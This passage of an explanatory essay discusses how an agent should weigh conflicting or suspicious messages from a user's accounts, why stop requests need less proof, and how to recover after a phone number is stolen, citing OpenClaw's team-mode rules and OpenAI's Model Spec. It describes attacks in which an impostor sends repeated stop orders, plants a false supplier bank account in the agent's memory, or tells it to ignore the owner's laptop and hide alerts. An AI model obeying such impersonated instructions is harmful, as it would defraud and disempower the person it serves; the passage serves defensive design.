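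The contradictory orders about the contract could mean that Alice has changed her mind or that a thief controls one of the accounts. As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an account is stolen, Alice contradicts an earlier order 2% of the time, and a thief would cause a contradiction half the time. A contradiction is then 25 times as likely if there is a thief, so seeing one raises the chance of theft to about 2.4%. Most contradictions would still come from Alice, so it is sensible to follow the later order when it concerns a meeting. For a valuable contract, a 2.4% chance of theft may be far too high.

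Following the later order also favours a thief, who can always send another message. The agent should hold the contract, which it can send later but can't recall once sent. It should ask Alice on her laptop, because asking either of the two accounts would repeat the mistake of Doug and Mira, the agents that checked a report of a stolen account by messaging that account.

The request to link a phone number deserves the most caution because the agent will treat every later message from that number as Alice's. Alice should name the exact number from her laptop and prove that she can receive messages on it, and the agent should notify her other accounts. OpenClaw has a comparable procedure for new devices. It can approve a device automatically if it connects to the machine and finds the device's key already there, under the operator's account. A device does not qualify for automatic approval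 just by being on the same network.

### Why stopping needs less proof

Suppose the agent is emailing a price list to 400 customers when an unknown number texts, "Stop, those are the wrong prices." Under a strict application of all three views, the agent should ignore the message. But if the prices are wrong, the harm grows every minute, and if the message is a prank, a short pause does very little harm. Suppose heeding a genuine warning prevents 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause causes. The threshold for acting is then 1/51, so the agent should pause if there is even a 2% chance that the message is genuine. It can check with Alice afterwards.

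The published rules support part of this. The October 2025 Spec requires an agent that delegates work to ensure that its sub-agents respect requests to stop. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, under the new edition, the model should not circumvent monitoring, correction or shutdown. Anthropic also applies less scrutiny to requests to be careful. None of these rules requires an agent to obey a stranger, and OpenClaw's team mode is stricter, since ordinary team members can stop only sessions they created or are responsible for. Pausing for an unknown number is an inference from the consequences.

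An impostor could use a "stop" instruction to delay a bid until the deadline has passed, or send a new one every few minutes so that the agent never finishes. He could also interrupt the agent while it is freezing a stolen bank card or removing his own access. If the agent replied that it had paused the price list, he would also learn what it was doing.

The agent can limit the damage by responding to the message with a pause rather than cancelling the task. The pause could end after ten minutes unless Alice confirms it, and repeated messages from unverified senders shouldn't extend it. The reply should reveal nothing about the task. Protective tasks and tasks with an imminent deadline should continue unless a verified principal stops them. The agent should also pause at a point where the work is safe to leave. OpenAI's older Spec similarly says models should plan for sudden shutdowns, for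 example by backing up data before an irreversible step.

An agent should decide whether the lower standard of proof applies by what the request does, not by whether it contains the word "stop". "Stop asking me for confirmation" and "stop sending alerts to the laptop" both remove protections, so they need as much proof as any other request for more power.

### After an identifier is stolen

Like a request to stop, a report that an account was stolen can justify suspending risky actions from that account, but it doesn't give the person who made the report any authority. Doug and Mira, for example, could have suspended payments and deletions for everyone until Andy confirmed his identity through a channel that didn't depend on the accounts reported stolen. False reports could still cause delays, so an agent needs to have such a channel in advance.

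OpenClaw's team mode has some of the most detailed published rules for what happens when a person's access is removed. When someone removes a member from a session, the runtime stops the work that the member started there and ends the resulting child agents and commands. Retrying an old message doesn't restore access, even after a restart. However, the work continues if the person's device still has permission to send messages, and a change to a role's definition applies only from the next message. Removing a saved model account as someone's default also leaves the login valid in existing chats until they revoke it with the provider.

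OpenClaw also has a rule for old command results that lack a record of who requested them. After a restart, the runtime shows such a result to people in the conversation but doesn't pass it to the model or start new work with it. This prevents the result from triggering work under the permissions of whoever created the session.

A thief is harder to remove than a colleague because his instructions are mixed with Alice's under the same identifier. The remaining advice is inference. Suppose a SIM swap lets him take over her phone number and she finds out on Friday. He may have had it for days, so the agent should distrust every message from it since she last confirmed the number from her laptop. It should also remove the number from every list and suspend any account it accepted because of a message from that number.

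Next, the agent should hold each pending or scheduled task that a suspect message created or changed, and Alice can confirm the genuine ones from her laptop. It shouldn't delete them all, because some are probably hers. If the runtime has merged the thief's words with hers into a single turn, the agent should hold everything that came from that turn.

Deleting the thief's messages does not remove notes the agent has already saved to its memory. The thief might have written that Alice's supplier has a new bank account, and the agent might have saved this as a fact. A model that uses memories to understand what Alice wants may later pay him without any new message. If the agent stores each note with a reference to the message it came from, the runtime can find and remove the suspect ones. Otherwise the safest course is to restore the memory from before the theft. The agent should also start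 a new conversation, so that the model no longer reads the thief's messages as Alice's.

The agent should judge each suspect restriction by its effect instead of deleting them all. If a message from the phone told the agent never to share salary data, keeping that rule until Alice reviews it does little harm. But the thief may also have told the agent to ignore her laptop or hide security alerts. The agent should suspend any rule that would prevent her from regaining control.

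Finally, the agent should list what it has already done on suspect instructions. OpenAI's older Spec recommended recording completed actions and how to reverse them, in case a task failed or someone shut the agent down. The same record would help here. With it, Alice can cancel a payment that hasn't cleared and withdraw access to a shared folder. If the thief has downloaded a payroll file, she can't recover it, but she can see which employees she has to warn.
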